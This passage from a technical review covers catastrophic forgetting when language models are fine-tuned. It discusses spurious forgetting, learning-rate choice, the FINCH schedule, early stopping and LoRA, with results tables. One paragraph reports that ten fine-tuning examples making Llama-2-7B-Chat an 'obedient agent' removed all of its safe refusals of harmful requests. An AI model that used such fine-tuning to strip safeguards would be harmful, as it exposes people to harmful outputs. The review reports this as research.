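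Their remedy, ProMoT, has a soft prompt learn the output format so that the model's weights don't have to. A soft prompt is a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. They first freeze the model and train the soft prompt, then freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model with it attached. For other tasks, the user removes the soft prompt. Models trained this way did about as well on the new task as ordinary fine-tuned ones and lost much less ability on other tasks. Some even improved on other tasks, such as the model trained on the true-or-false task, which summarised better than before. Much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from learning the format, and the model could learn the task without it. But ProMoT prevents the loss rather than reversing it, so it doesn't show that a model already stuck on "True" and "False" can recover.

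### Do examples in the prompt bring the ability back?

If the model is only misidentifying the task, a few worked examples in the prompt should correct the error. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, using chat models they had trained with LoRA on a series of classification tasks. The table gives average scores on four general tests, measured by how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces.

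| Model | No examples, before | No examples, after | Five examples, before | Five examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 42.2 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | 50.7 | 45.5 | 56.3 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.9 | 40.1 | 54.0 | 48.1 |

Examples did not repair any of the three. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they had added 4 points before fine-tuning and cost 11 points after it.

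Despite this apparent evidence against the task-inference account, Jiang and colleagues defend a version of it. They summarise a task as a function vector, built from the outputs of the ten attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another) that matter most when the model works out a task from examples. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes which function a prompt activates and mostly leaves the functions themselves in place. Examples help only if the model uses them to identify the task, and fine-tuning may have weakened that skill. Failure to recover an ability with examples is therefore weaker evidence of erasure than it first appears, though success would be good evidence that the ability survived.

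Some abilities also recovered without any attempt to restore them. In one series of fine-tuning tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% after the fourth.

### Brief retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test that distinguishes losing knowledge from losing access to it. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, including details such as birthdays and employers. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

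"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" tested whether a model fine-tuned on questions about new people had lost the facts it had learned about earlier ones. The model was retrained for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested on the other half. The retraining half contained none of the answers to the test half, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100% when retrained within the first 150 steps of fine-tuning on the new people, and 96% when retrained at the end. The paper calls this spurious forgetting because the model had kept almost all the facts but lost its learned way of answering that type of question.

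The same researchers saw something similar in a real 7-billion-parameter model. Ten training examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to see itself as an obedient agent cut its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because refusing is a simple behaviour and ten examples might teach it to a model that never had it.

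*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used fine-tuning to remove a model's ability to write stories with a twist, then taught it again. The model needed fewer examples than a control model and reached a lower loss, so some of the ability had survived. At the lower of two learning rates, the fine-tuned model's activations had lost no meaningful amount of the information needed to recognise the type of story.

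### What happens when the network is full

None of these experiments tested a network with no capacity left. Earlier work estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a small model trained on enough text eventually fills up. To create one, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained two 6-million-parameter models on English and Spanish text, the first on 20 tokens per parameter and the second on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like that from pretraining.

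The lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one improved its Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. This is the best evidence for overwriting, because the penalty gave the model a signal about what to keep, so the lack of such a signal can't explain the forgetting.

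A model may also become fragile before it is full. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving with more text. But after instruction tuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. (Two of the paper's authors, Springer and Raghunathan, also wrote the paper with Kotha on task inference, so these are hardly rival camps.)

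To find out why, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. Noise contains nothing to learn, so competition for storage can't be the reason. Their simplified theory, for a two-layer linear network, gives one. Pretraining picks up features of the data one at a time, strongest first. Learning the $n$-th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

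$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the noise and $d$ the width of the network. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, each new one adds more damage under noise than it removes. A long-trained model has learned many weak features, and almost any change to its weights disturbs some of them.

Whether this applies to a 7-billion-parameter model depends partly on how heavily it was trained for its size:

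| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek and colleagues, lightly trained | 0.12 billion | 20 | learned without forgetting |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 trillion | about 260 | not tested |
| OLMo-7B | up to 3 trillion | about 430 | no harm from longer pretraining |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | not tested |
| OLMo-1B | over 2.5 trillion | over 2,500 | longer pretraining did harm |
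| Marek and colleagues, heavily trained | 100 billion | 17,000 | had to trade old for new |

By tokens per parameter alone, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are below the level at which OLMo-1B had trouble, though Llama-3-8B comes fairly close. This is a rough guide, because Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 46 million parameters, and the kind of text matters as well as the amount.

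The losses described earlier in this report also probably didn't happen because the network ran out of capacity. Riemer and colleagues removed most of the forgetting in their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by adding a KL penalty, and the model still learned most of what ordinary fine-tuning had taught it, which it couldn't have done with no capacity left.

### Why larger models forgot more in some studies

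Marek and colleagues also report that larger models forget less. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen 2.5, where the 14-billion-parameter model lost the most, and a 2023 study by Luo, Yang and colleagues also suggested that larger models forget more. The studies held different things constant, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss. A larger model reaches that loss with less text, so it has more spare capacity, and by design it has no more to lose than the smaller one. In a published model family, however, the larger models have a lower pretraining loss and higher test scores, so they have more to lose. This can't be the full explanation, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost the largest share of its score.

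The amount of fine-tuning probably explains more. Marek and colleagues stopped each run when the model reached a fixed loss on the new data, so every model learned the new material equally well. Riemer and colleagues trained models of every size with the same number of steps, the same LoRA rank and the same learning rate, which they had chosen on the 3-billion-parameter model. Those settings may have been too aggressive for the 14-billion-parameter model, which also gained the most on the new tasks. That gain is consistent with the model having moved further towards the narrow data.

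The two groups also measured forgetting differently. Marek and colleagues mostly tracked how well a model predicts ordinary text. Riemer's average includes tests scored on generated text, where a change in how the model answers can ruin the score even if the model keeps its knowledge. An earlier study by Ramasesh and others found less forgetting in larger models. Wang and colleagues argue that this study was unlikely to detect format specialisation because its tasks mostly shared one format, such as a series of classification tasks.

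A fair comparison of the Qwen sizes would tune the learning rate for each one and stop every run at the same loss on the new task. Until someone does that, it seems safest to assume that larger models do have more spare capacity but that it won't protect them from badly chosen training settings.

### Access goes first, then the ability itself

The two accounts may describe different stages of the same fine-tuning run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half. They could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and this ability faded only after orders of magnitude more steps.

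The learning rate $\eta$ affected the stages differently. Adam moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ per step. If every step pushes a weight the same way, it moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but if the pushes are random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Reaching a distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \quad\text{(steady push)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2 \quad\text{(random drift)}$$

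The models stopped using the deleted rules and, on a different schedule, lost the ability to interpret them. A learning rate ten times lower would delay the first change tenfold and the second a hundredfold. This suggests that noise in the updates erodes the ability. It may also help explain why Zheng and colleagues, who fine-tuned at a low rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, still recovered 96% of the old answers after a long run.

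The same researchers trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. If they reintroduced French before step 100, the model recovered it immediately, but after that it relearned French much less easily. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters also stopped showing an ability before it became hard to recover, but only in some cases.

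Palit and colleagues found two similar processes in stored facts, and worked out how the faster one hides them. Call the change in the network's internal representation of an old fact $\Delta h_a$. It has two parts:

$$\Delta h_a = s + \varepsilon_a$$

The shift $s$ is the same for all the old facts. It arises because questions about facts resemble each other, so training on new facts also moves the old ones towards the new answers. The shift hides the old answers but preserves the differences between the facts, so subtracting $s$ makes the old facts readable again. The part $\varepsilon_a$ differs from fact to fact, grows slowly and does lasting damage.

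When OLMo 2 1B was fine-tuned on facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed before it had learned almost any of the new ones, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When it was fine-tuned on who makes certain real products, its recall of old facts never recovered on its own. A product's type hints at its maker, so the shift shared across the training examples stayed useful and training did not undo it. In both cases, removing the largest single component of the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

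Repairs of this kind need careful interpretation because they use the initial model's weights, and undoing the whole update would restore every ability even if fine-tuning had erased it. Palit's result is more convincing because one component per matrix is probably too simple to contain so many separate facts. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) did nearly the reverse. They kept the largest components of each update and discarded the many small ones, which they regard as random noise from training. Over 14 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, this recovered about 81% of the lost performance and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new tasks.

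The large components can't be both the main cause of damage and the part worth keeping in the same run, but the two studies used quite different runs. Palit and colleagues tracked recall of single facts. Abro and Tahir measured general benchmarks, where only 30 of 126 results fell by 3 points or more and 55 rose. A shared shift may dominate when a model learns new facts, and random drift may dominate when a longer run leaves most abilities intact.

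*HyperRepair* (2026) avoids the problem of borrowing from the initial weights by freezing the fine-tuned model and attaching a small network that corrects its activations. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the initial models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their domain. A small add-on is unlikely to contain that much general ability, so most of it was probably still in the fine-tuned weights.

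Someone with a damaged 7-billion-parameter model can test whether an ability survived by rewording a few dozen failed prompts and adding examples to them. This takes very little compute, and any recovery shows that the ability is still there. If neither change works, a short retraining run on general instructions can still reveal the ability, provided the test uses kinds of request that were not in the retraining data. For example, if a model retrained on letters and summaries can do arithmetic again, the retraining is very unlikely to have taught it the arithmetic.

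## Does a smaller learning rate or a shorter run prevent forgetting?

If narrow fine-tuning often leaves abilities in place but hard to elicit, a lower learning rate or a shorter run might keep them easier to elicit. Lowering the learning rate prevents much of the forgetting, although the model then learns some tasks less well. Stopping sooner helps less, because much of the damage happens early.

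Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on 4,046 examples of tool use, where the model has to pick a software tool and fill in its inputs. They made two passes through the data each time and changed only the learning rate and the batch size. The scores are averages over three runs:

| | Tool use | IFEval | HumanEval | MMLU | Average of six general tests |
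|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 41.2 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| Rate 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 63.5 |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 | 54.3 |

The higher learning rate gained one more point on tool use, which is one question out of 97, but lost nine more points on the general tests. Choosing the settings by the tool-use score alone would have meant picking the worse model. The extra losses were mostly on tests that score generated text, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

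Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions, and it learned more and forgot less at the lower of two learning rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, its MMLU score rose 9.3 points, but its average on five other tests fell 33.0 points. At 10⁻⁵ with smaller batches, its MMLU score rose 12.1 points and its average on the other tests did not fall.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on medical calculations from patient notes. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ improved accuracy on the calculations from 53.4% to 55.8%, but lowered the average score on IFEval, HumanEval and a set of school mathematics problems from 69.2% to 38.1%.

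### Why the size of a step matters

Prashant and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much a single training step can raise the loss on old material. If the current batch has a loss of $L_B$ and the learning rate is $\eta$,

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L_B} + C_2\,\eta^2 L_B$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. At small learning rates the first term dominates, so the limit is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, inputs and weights that stay within a bounded range, and activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside the network) whose first and second derivatives are bounded. It has three steps:

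1. Under these assumptions, there is a limit to how strongly a small change in the weights can affect the log-probability of any answer, and to how sharply that effect can curve.
2. One step moves the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient $g$. A Taylor expansion then shows that the log-probability of an old answer changes by at most a constant times $\eta\lVert g\rVert$ plus a constant times $\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the gradient.
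3. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{L_B}$. At each token, the gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total gap to $\sqrt{2L}$ for a token with loss $L$.

For example, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.693. The gap is 0.5 on the correct token plus 0.5 spread over the others, or 1 in total, which is below the limit of $\sqrt{1.386} \approx 1.18$.

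Prashant and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight, so actual forgetting may be far below it. The bound covers the worst case over all old examples and doesn't depend on a step's direction, so a step that improves the model on old material has the same limit as one that harms it.

The experiments also used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a high loss needn't mean a large step, and the proof's link between the two may not hold in practice. One control experiment fits this reading. Cutting the maximum gradient length from 1 to 0.01 should make training much gentler under plain gradient descent, but in this experiment it reduced Qwen3-4B's average general loss only from 9.6 points to 8.3.

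A lower rate also needs more steps, so a limit on each step doesn't settle how much a whole run forgets. If the rate is halved and the number of steps doubles, the first terms of the bound add up to about the same total, while the second terms add up to half as much. Lin and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task and a step size $\lambda$, they limit the rise in loss on general material to

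$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

with constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. The first term depends only on how much the model learns, and smaller steps shrink only the second. Prashant and colleagues object that this proof assumes a limited change per step instead of deriving it, and that its approximation errors add up over many small steps. Still, both formulas suggest that lowering the rate helps up to a point and then stops helping.

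### A learning rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues used their bound to design FINCH, a schedule that lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. At step $i$ the rate is

$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L_i + \varepsilon}},\; 5\times10^{-5}\right), \qquad \bar L_i = 0.9\,\bar L_{i-1} + 0.1\,L_{B_i}$$

where $\bar L_i$ is a smoothed average of recent batch losses and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The user chooses $\eta_{\text{base}}$ by trying several values.

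With a base rate of 10⁻⁵, the schedule sets the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶ when the smoothed loss is 4 and to 2 × 10⁻⁵ when it is 0.25. The schedule is designed to keep the rate times the square root of the loss constant, and this product is 10⁻⁵ in both cases. With a constant rate, the product would be four times larger at a loss of 4 than at 0.25. The schedule also caps the rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a base rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the cap applies at a loss of 0.25, where the rate would otherwise be 6 × 10⁻⁵.

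Smoothing limits how much a single difficult batch changes the learning rate. If the average loss is 1 and the next batch has a loss of 4, the average rises to 1.3 and the rate falls by about 12%. FINCH therefore mostly makes training start slowly and speed up as the model learns. The usual schedule, which Prashant and colleagues used for the other methods, raises the rate over the first 5% of steps and then lowers it for the rest of the run.

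The researchers' hardest test of learning used 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They tested the new facts with 400 reworded multiple-choice questions, and averaged the change in general ability over HellaSwag, WinoGrande, IFEval and MMLU. For the small fixed learning rate, they picked the highest rate that lowered general test scores by less than 2 points.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on new facts (%) | Average general change (points) |
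|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 53.5 | 0 |
| | standard | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| | small fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| | FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 52.8 | 0 |
| | standard | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| | small fixed rate | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| | FINCH | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Models trained with FINCH learned as much as they did with standard training and kept their general abilities about as well as they did with the small fixed learning rate. With LoRA or a penalty on weight changes, they learned nearly as much as with standard training but forgot more than with FINCH. They learned much less with most methods that give difficult tokens less weight.

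Over both models and all three datasets (authors, chemistry and Galician), the average changes add up to −61.9 points for standard training, −4.9 for the small fixed rate and −3.9 for FINCH, a 93% reduction from standard training. FINCH's advantage over the small fixed rate is therefore almost entirely that it learns the new data better. That advantage was smaller on the other datasets. In Galician, a judge model rated Llama-3-8B's answers as equal to or better than the initial model's 94.0% of the time with the small rate, 97.0% with standard training and 98.5% with FINCH.

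FINCH doesn't prevent every decline in performance. Qwen3-4B lost 5.1 points on MMLU after Galician training. After the author training, its stated confidence matched its accuracy less well than before, though the mismatch grew less than with standard training. The experiments also don't include an ordinary schedule with a much longer warm-up, so it's hard to know whether following the loss matters or whether any slow start would work.

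### What a low rate costs

Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English until each reached the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates, again to a fixed loss. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting only down to a certain rate. Below that, the models followed nearly the same path in smaller steps, so forgetting stayed the same and the number of steps grew in inverse proportion to the rate.

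A run that needs 225 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would need about 2,250 at 10⁻⁶. With 3,600 training pairs in batches of 16, that is ten passes through the data instead of one. Prashant and colleagues stopped at five passes, so their small fixed rate may have scored badly on the invented authors partly because training ended too soon. A longer run at that rate would show how much of the gap remains.

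Smaller batches give more training steps for the same number of passes through the data. In the tool-use experiment, two passes took about 506 steps with batches of 16 and about 126 with batches of 64. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives 0.0051 for the first run and 0.0063 for the second, and this similarity may explain why the two runs learned about equally well. Joshi and colleagues found that, below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, batches of 16 generally matched or beat larger ones on the new task without worse forgetting. Replay also shortens the run, because it allows a high learning rate with little forgetting.

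For some tasks, a low learning rate also reduces how much the model learns. After training on chemistry questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 on general tests. After training on 1,501 questions from the American bar exam, it gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on general tests. When Joshi and colleagues limited the general loss to 2 points, the gain on the bar exam shrank to 7.3.

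Many of the bar exam test questions reword training questions, so memorising the training material helps. The task about invented authors also requires memorising, and a small fixed learning rate did badly on both tasks. Perhaps a model has to change more to store new facts than to apply knowledge it already has in a new format, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

### Does stopping early help?

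The best-known argument against early stopping comes from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024). Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using LoRA, with ranks from 8 to 256 and 260 steps of 32 examples. The two datasets were OpenOrca, which contains instructions with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 100 news articles published after the model's training. To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski gave the fine-tuned model Wikipedia text and computed its loss on the initial model's predictions instead of the real next words. This detects changes that accuracy can hide. In one test, accuracy on science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model answered about a third of the questions differently from the initial model.

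Forgetting, $L_f$, rose in a straight line as the fine-tuning loss, $L_{ft}$, fell:

$$L_f = -c\,L_{ft} + s$$

On OpenOrca, $c$ was about 1.73 and $s$ about 2.05, so each drop of 0.1 in the fine-tuning loss came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting. The line explained 95% of the variation on OpenOrca and 97% on the news articles. Forgetting also followed a shifted power law in the number of trained weights $P$ and the number of steps $N$. With its constants combined, it is

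$$L_f(P,N) = s' - c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

For OpenOrca, the fitted values are approximately $s' = 0.986$, $c' = 0.0035$, $a = 388{,}000$, $b = 23.6$, $\alpha = 0.035$, $\beta = 0.147$ and $\rho = 7.69$. At rank 8, LoRA trains about 20 million weights, and the formula gives a forgetting score of about 0.71 at step 50, where the fit begins, 0.82 at step 130 and 0.87 at step 260. Forgetting rises fast and then levels off, so halving the run from 260 steps to 130 lowers the score by only about 0.05. Raising the rank to 256 increases the score at step 260 to only about 0.92.

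Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights can avoid forgetting. A shorter run does forget less, but the paper's linear fit predicts a fixed amount of forgetting for each level of learning, so the shorter run would forget less only because it also learns less.

Later work contradicts that last point. Kalajdzievski varied the rank and the number of steps but kept to one training recipe, so the results don't cover other learning rates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter base models on conversation data at a range of learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Models trained at higher rates scored lower on six general tests.

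In a single training step, doubling the learning rate roughly doubled how far the network's internal representations rotated away from the initial model's, but less than doubled the drop in loss. For example, a small step might lower the loss by 0.10 and cause one unit of rotation, while a step twice as large lowers it by 0.15 and causes two units. Lowering the loss by 0.30 would then take three small steps, with three units of rotation, or two large steps, with four units.

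These were small base models learning to chat, a broader task than learning from a narrow dataset, but Joshi and colleagues' two tool-use runs support the same conclusion in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Kalajdzievski found that the straight line doesn't always fit. Across a set of other fine-tuning setups, including one that trained only the top three layers, the line explained 19% of the variation, while the power law explained 87%.

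The narrower claim, that stopping early doesn't prevent forgetting, has held up better. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in training and concluded that fewer passes wouldn't have prevented it. A third pass at a low rate brought slightly more learning and hardly any more forgetting. The order in which a model learns may explain why stopping early doesn't help. Wang and colleagues found that their model learned the answer format of the training data before the task itself, so a run that stops early can leave the model with the harmful formatting habit and without most of the benefit.

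### Finding a rate that works

No single learning rate is safe for every model and dataset. Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry at 3 × 10⁻⁵ with little loss of general ability, but Shi and colleagues' smaller models lost 35 points on generation tests at a lower rate, 10⁻⁵. Shi and colleagues' very short training answers may explain part of the difference, and the tests may also contribute. For the tool-use comparison, Joshi and colleagues ran the general tests without a chat template, which could hide habits that appear only after the template's marker for the assistant's turn.

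Lin and colleagues also point to how many tokens in each training answer have a low probability under the model. In their theory, the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of these tokens. This fits one of their results. A model trained to classify products by giving only the label did about as well at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁶, but when the training answers also included reasoning, the higher rate was clearly worse.

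Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. Someone choosing a learning rate therefore has to test general abilities, but a few tests may be enough. In their experiments, three tests (MMLU, a set of mathematics problems, and a test of refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine general tests.

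They also suggest a search for good settings. It starts with batches of 16 and a rate in the middle of the list. If the general average drops by more than 2 points, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise it uses a higher one. When no rates are left to try, the search takes the run with the best sum of new-task gain and general change, and checks whether a larger batch improves it. On their three tasks this took four runs instead of 21. It found the best settings for tool use and chemistry, and for the bar exam it came within 2.7 points of the best sum. They worked this out from runs they had already done, so the search still needs a test on new tasks. Their rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, are also for full fine-tuning. For LoRA, Prashant and colleagues searched among much higher rates, starting at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

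## Does training only a low-rank adapter prevent forgetting?

LoRA often reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it, even though it freezes the original weights. Riemer and colleagues' LoRA-trained Qwen model, for example, still lost 17.1 points. How much LoRA helps depends partly on whether it learns the new task as well as full fine-tuning does, and partly on how far the training settings let the adapter move the model's effective weights.

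### Where the belief comes from

The best-known evidence comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, a base model released in 2023. They trained it on programming and mathematics, using question-answer pairs (about 110,000 for programming and 395,000 for mathematics) and, in separate runs, up to 20 billion tokens of raw text per subject. They tested LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

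HumanEval measured learning in programming, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, measured learning in mathematics. The general score is the average of the scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. All scores are percentages, and LoRA has a rank of 256 unless marked otherwise.

| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | General, full | General, LoRA |
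|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, pairs | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Programming, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics, pairs | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

The new-task scores are the best that each method reached, but the general scores mostly come from late in training, so the two kinds of score in a row may not come from the same model.

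The title "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" fits the paper's programming results. After four epochs on question-answer pairs, ranks 16 and 64 had learned less than full fine-tuning, reaching only 35.8% and 41.7% on HumanEval. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning and still forgot less, which is the strongest evidence in LoRA's favour. In mathematics the two methods forgot about equally, but full fine-tuning learned nine points more on raw text. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting in programming, and full fine-tuning in mathematics, which is a more modest claim than the title suggests.

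All three general tests are also scored by the probability the model assigns to given answers, and Llama-2-7B had no chat behaviour to lose. The study therefore couldn't detect the damage to written answers that Shi and colleagues later found in chat models.

### How a small adapter can make a large change

LoRA limits the shape of the change to a weight matrix but not its size. With a rank of 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$, and for an input $h$ the adapted matrix produces

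$$W h = W_0 h + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, b\,(a \cdot h)$$

The second term pushes the output in the direction $b$ whenever $a \cdot h$ isn't zero, and it can grow without limit as $\alpha$, $a$ and $b$ grow. Since every reply in a chat model follows the same template token, an adapter that responds to that token could change every reply, even if it has few weights.

In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted GPT-2 Large, a base model with 774 million parameters, to medical abstracts using a rank-1 adapter on one matrix per layer. The adapter had 92,160 weights, about 0.012% as many as the model. The table shows changes in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss (lower is better), and in accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions.

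| Learning rate | Medical perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity | ARC-Easy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | −3.2% | +0.1% | −0.1 |
| 10⁻³ | −7.4% | +1.1% | −1.2 |
| 10⁻² | −7.7% | +10.4% | −4.7 |

Compared with the middle rate, the highest rate brought almost no extra learning and did about ten times as much damage on Wikipedia text. A theoretical study is consistent with this. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analysed a simplified attention network and found signs of a sharp transition between forgetting and not forgetting as the size of the low-rank change grows.

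Yao and colleagues attribute forgetting more to the direction of the weight change than to its size. They argue that LoRA's update $BA$ can add output directions that the original matrix couldn't produce, whereas their method, GAIN, only rescales the matrix's existing rows or columns. This argument has little force for a square matrix of full rank, which can already produce every direction. Their measurements are more informative. After training on eight domains in sequence, the ten strongest directions of the adapted matrices overlapped with the original ones by 0.53 under LoRA and 0.91 under a version of GAIN, on a scale where 1 means no change.

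After the same training sequence, LoRA's perplexity on the earlier domains was 28.0% higher than the initial model's in Mistral-7B and 36.1% higher in Qwen2.5-7B, while GAIN's was about 7% lower in both. But GAIN also learns less. In GPT-2 Large, its basic version lowered medical perplexity by 2.9% right after medical training, compared with 9.8% for LoRA. Part of GAIN's advantage could come from changing the model less.

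### Comparisons at equal learning

A method that learns less usually forgets less, so the most useful comparisons are the ones where LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning. Prashant and colleagues come close to this by keeping the version of each model that did best on the new task. The table covers their three datasets, and general change is the average of the same four tests as in the FINCH results.

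| Data and model | New task, full | New task, LoRA | General change, full | General change, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors, Qwen3-4B | 83.5 | 82.3 | −9.6 | −7.4 |
| Authors, Llama-3-8B | 83.3 | 82.0 | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 51.7 | −10.9 | −2.1 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8 | 53.3 | −9.6 | −2.1 |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 | 90.5 | −14.3 | −13.4 |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 97.0 | −8.5 | −6.1 |

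LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in all six cases, and about 41% less in total. The largest reduction, on chemistry with Qwen3-4B, came with almost 11 points less learning. Where the two methods learned equally well, LoRA reduced forgetting by 1 to 4 points, so most of the forgetting remained.

The averages also obscure some large losses on individual benchmarks. After Galician training, Qwen3-4B lost 45.6 points on IFEval with LoRA and 25.1 with full fine-tuning, but a gain on WinoGrande kept LoRA's average slightly ahead. After author training, the same model lost 16.4 points on TruthfulQA with LoRA and 13.9 with full fine-tuning. Prashant and colleagues tested LoRA only at high learning rates, so it might cause less forgetting at lower ones.

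*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that full fine-tuning forgets more than LoRA when both fit the new task equally well. At large learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. This reversal came with many "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the fine-tuned weight matrix with no close match in the original.

### Comparisons at unequal learning

Shi and colleagues tested LoRA on 3- to 4-billion-parameter chat models, using a rank of 16, an $\alpha$ of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Average forgetting fell from 28.1 points with full fine-tuning to 13.7 with LoRA, but acquisition also fell, from 15.2 points to 5.1. The models therefore lost 2.7 points of general performance for each point gained with LoRA, compared with 1.8 with full fine-tuning.

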